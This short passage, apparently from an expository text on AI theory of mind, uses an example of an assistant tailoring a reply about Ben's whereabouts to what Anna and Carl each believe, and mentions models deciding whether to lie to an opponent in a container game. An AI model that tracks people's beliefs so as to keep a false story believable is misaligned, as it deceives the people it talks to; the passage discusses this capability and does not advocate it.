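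But if Anna then mentions that she has just seen Ben at the bakery, the same reply would make her suspicious. The assistant has to infer that she no longer believes he is in Leeds, although nobody has told her he isn't there. Carl hasn't seen Ben, so he would still believe the reply. If the assistant relied on a fixed habit or a record of what Ben told them, it would give both the same answer. To answer each of them correctly, it has to keep track of what they now believe.

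Some models can represent what another agent believes in a simple setting, such as when deciding whether to lie to an opponent in Ackerman's container game. But the game's text described everything the opponent had seen, and models don't have a record like that for most users or testers.
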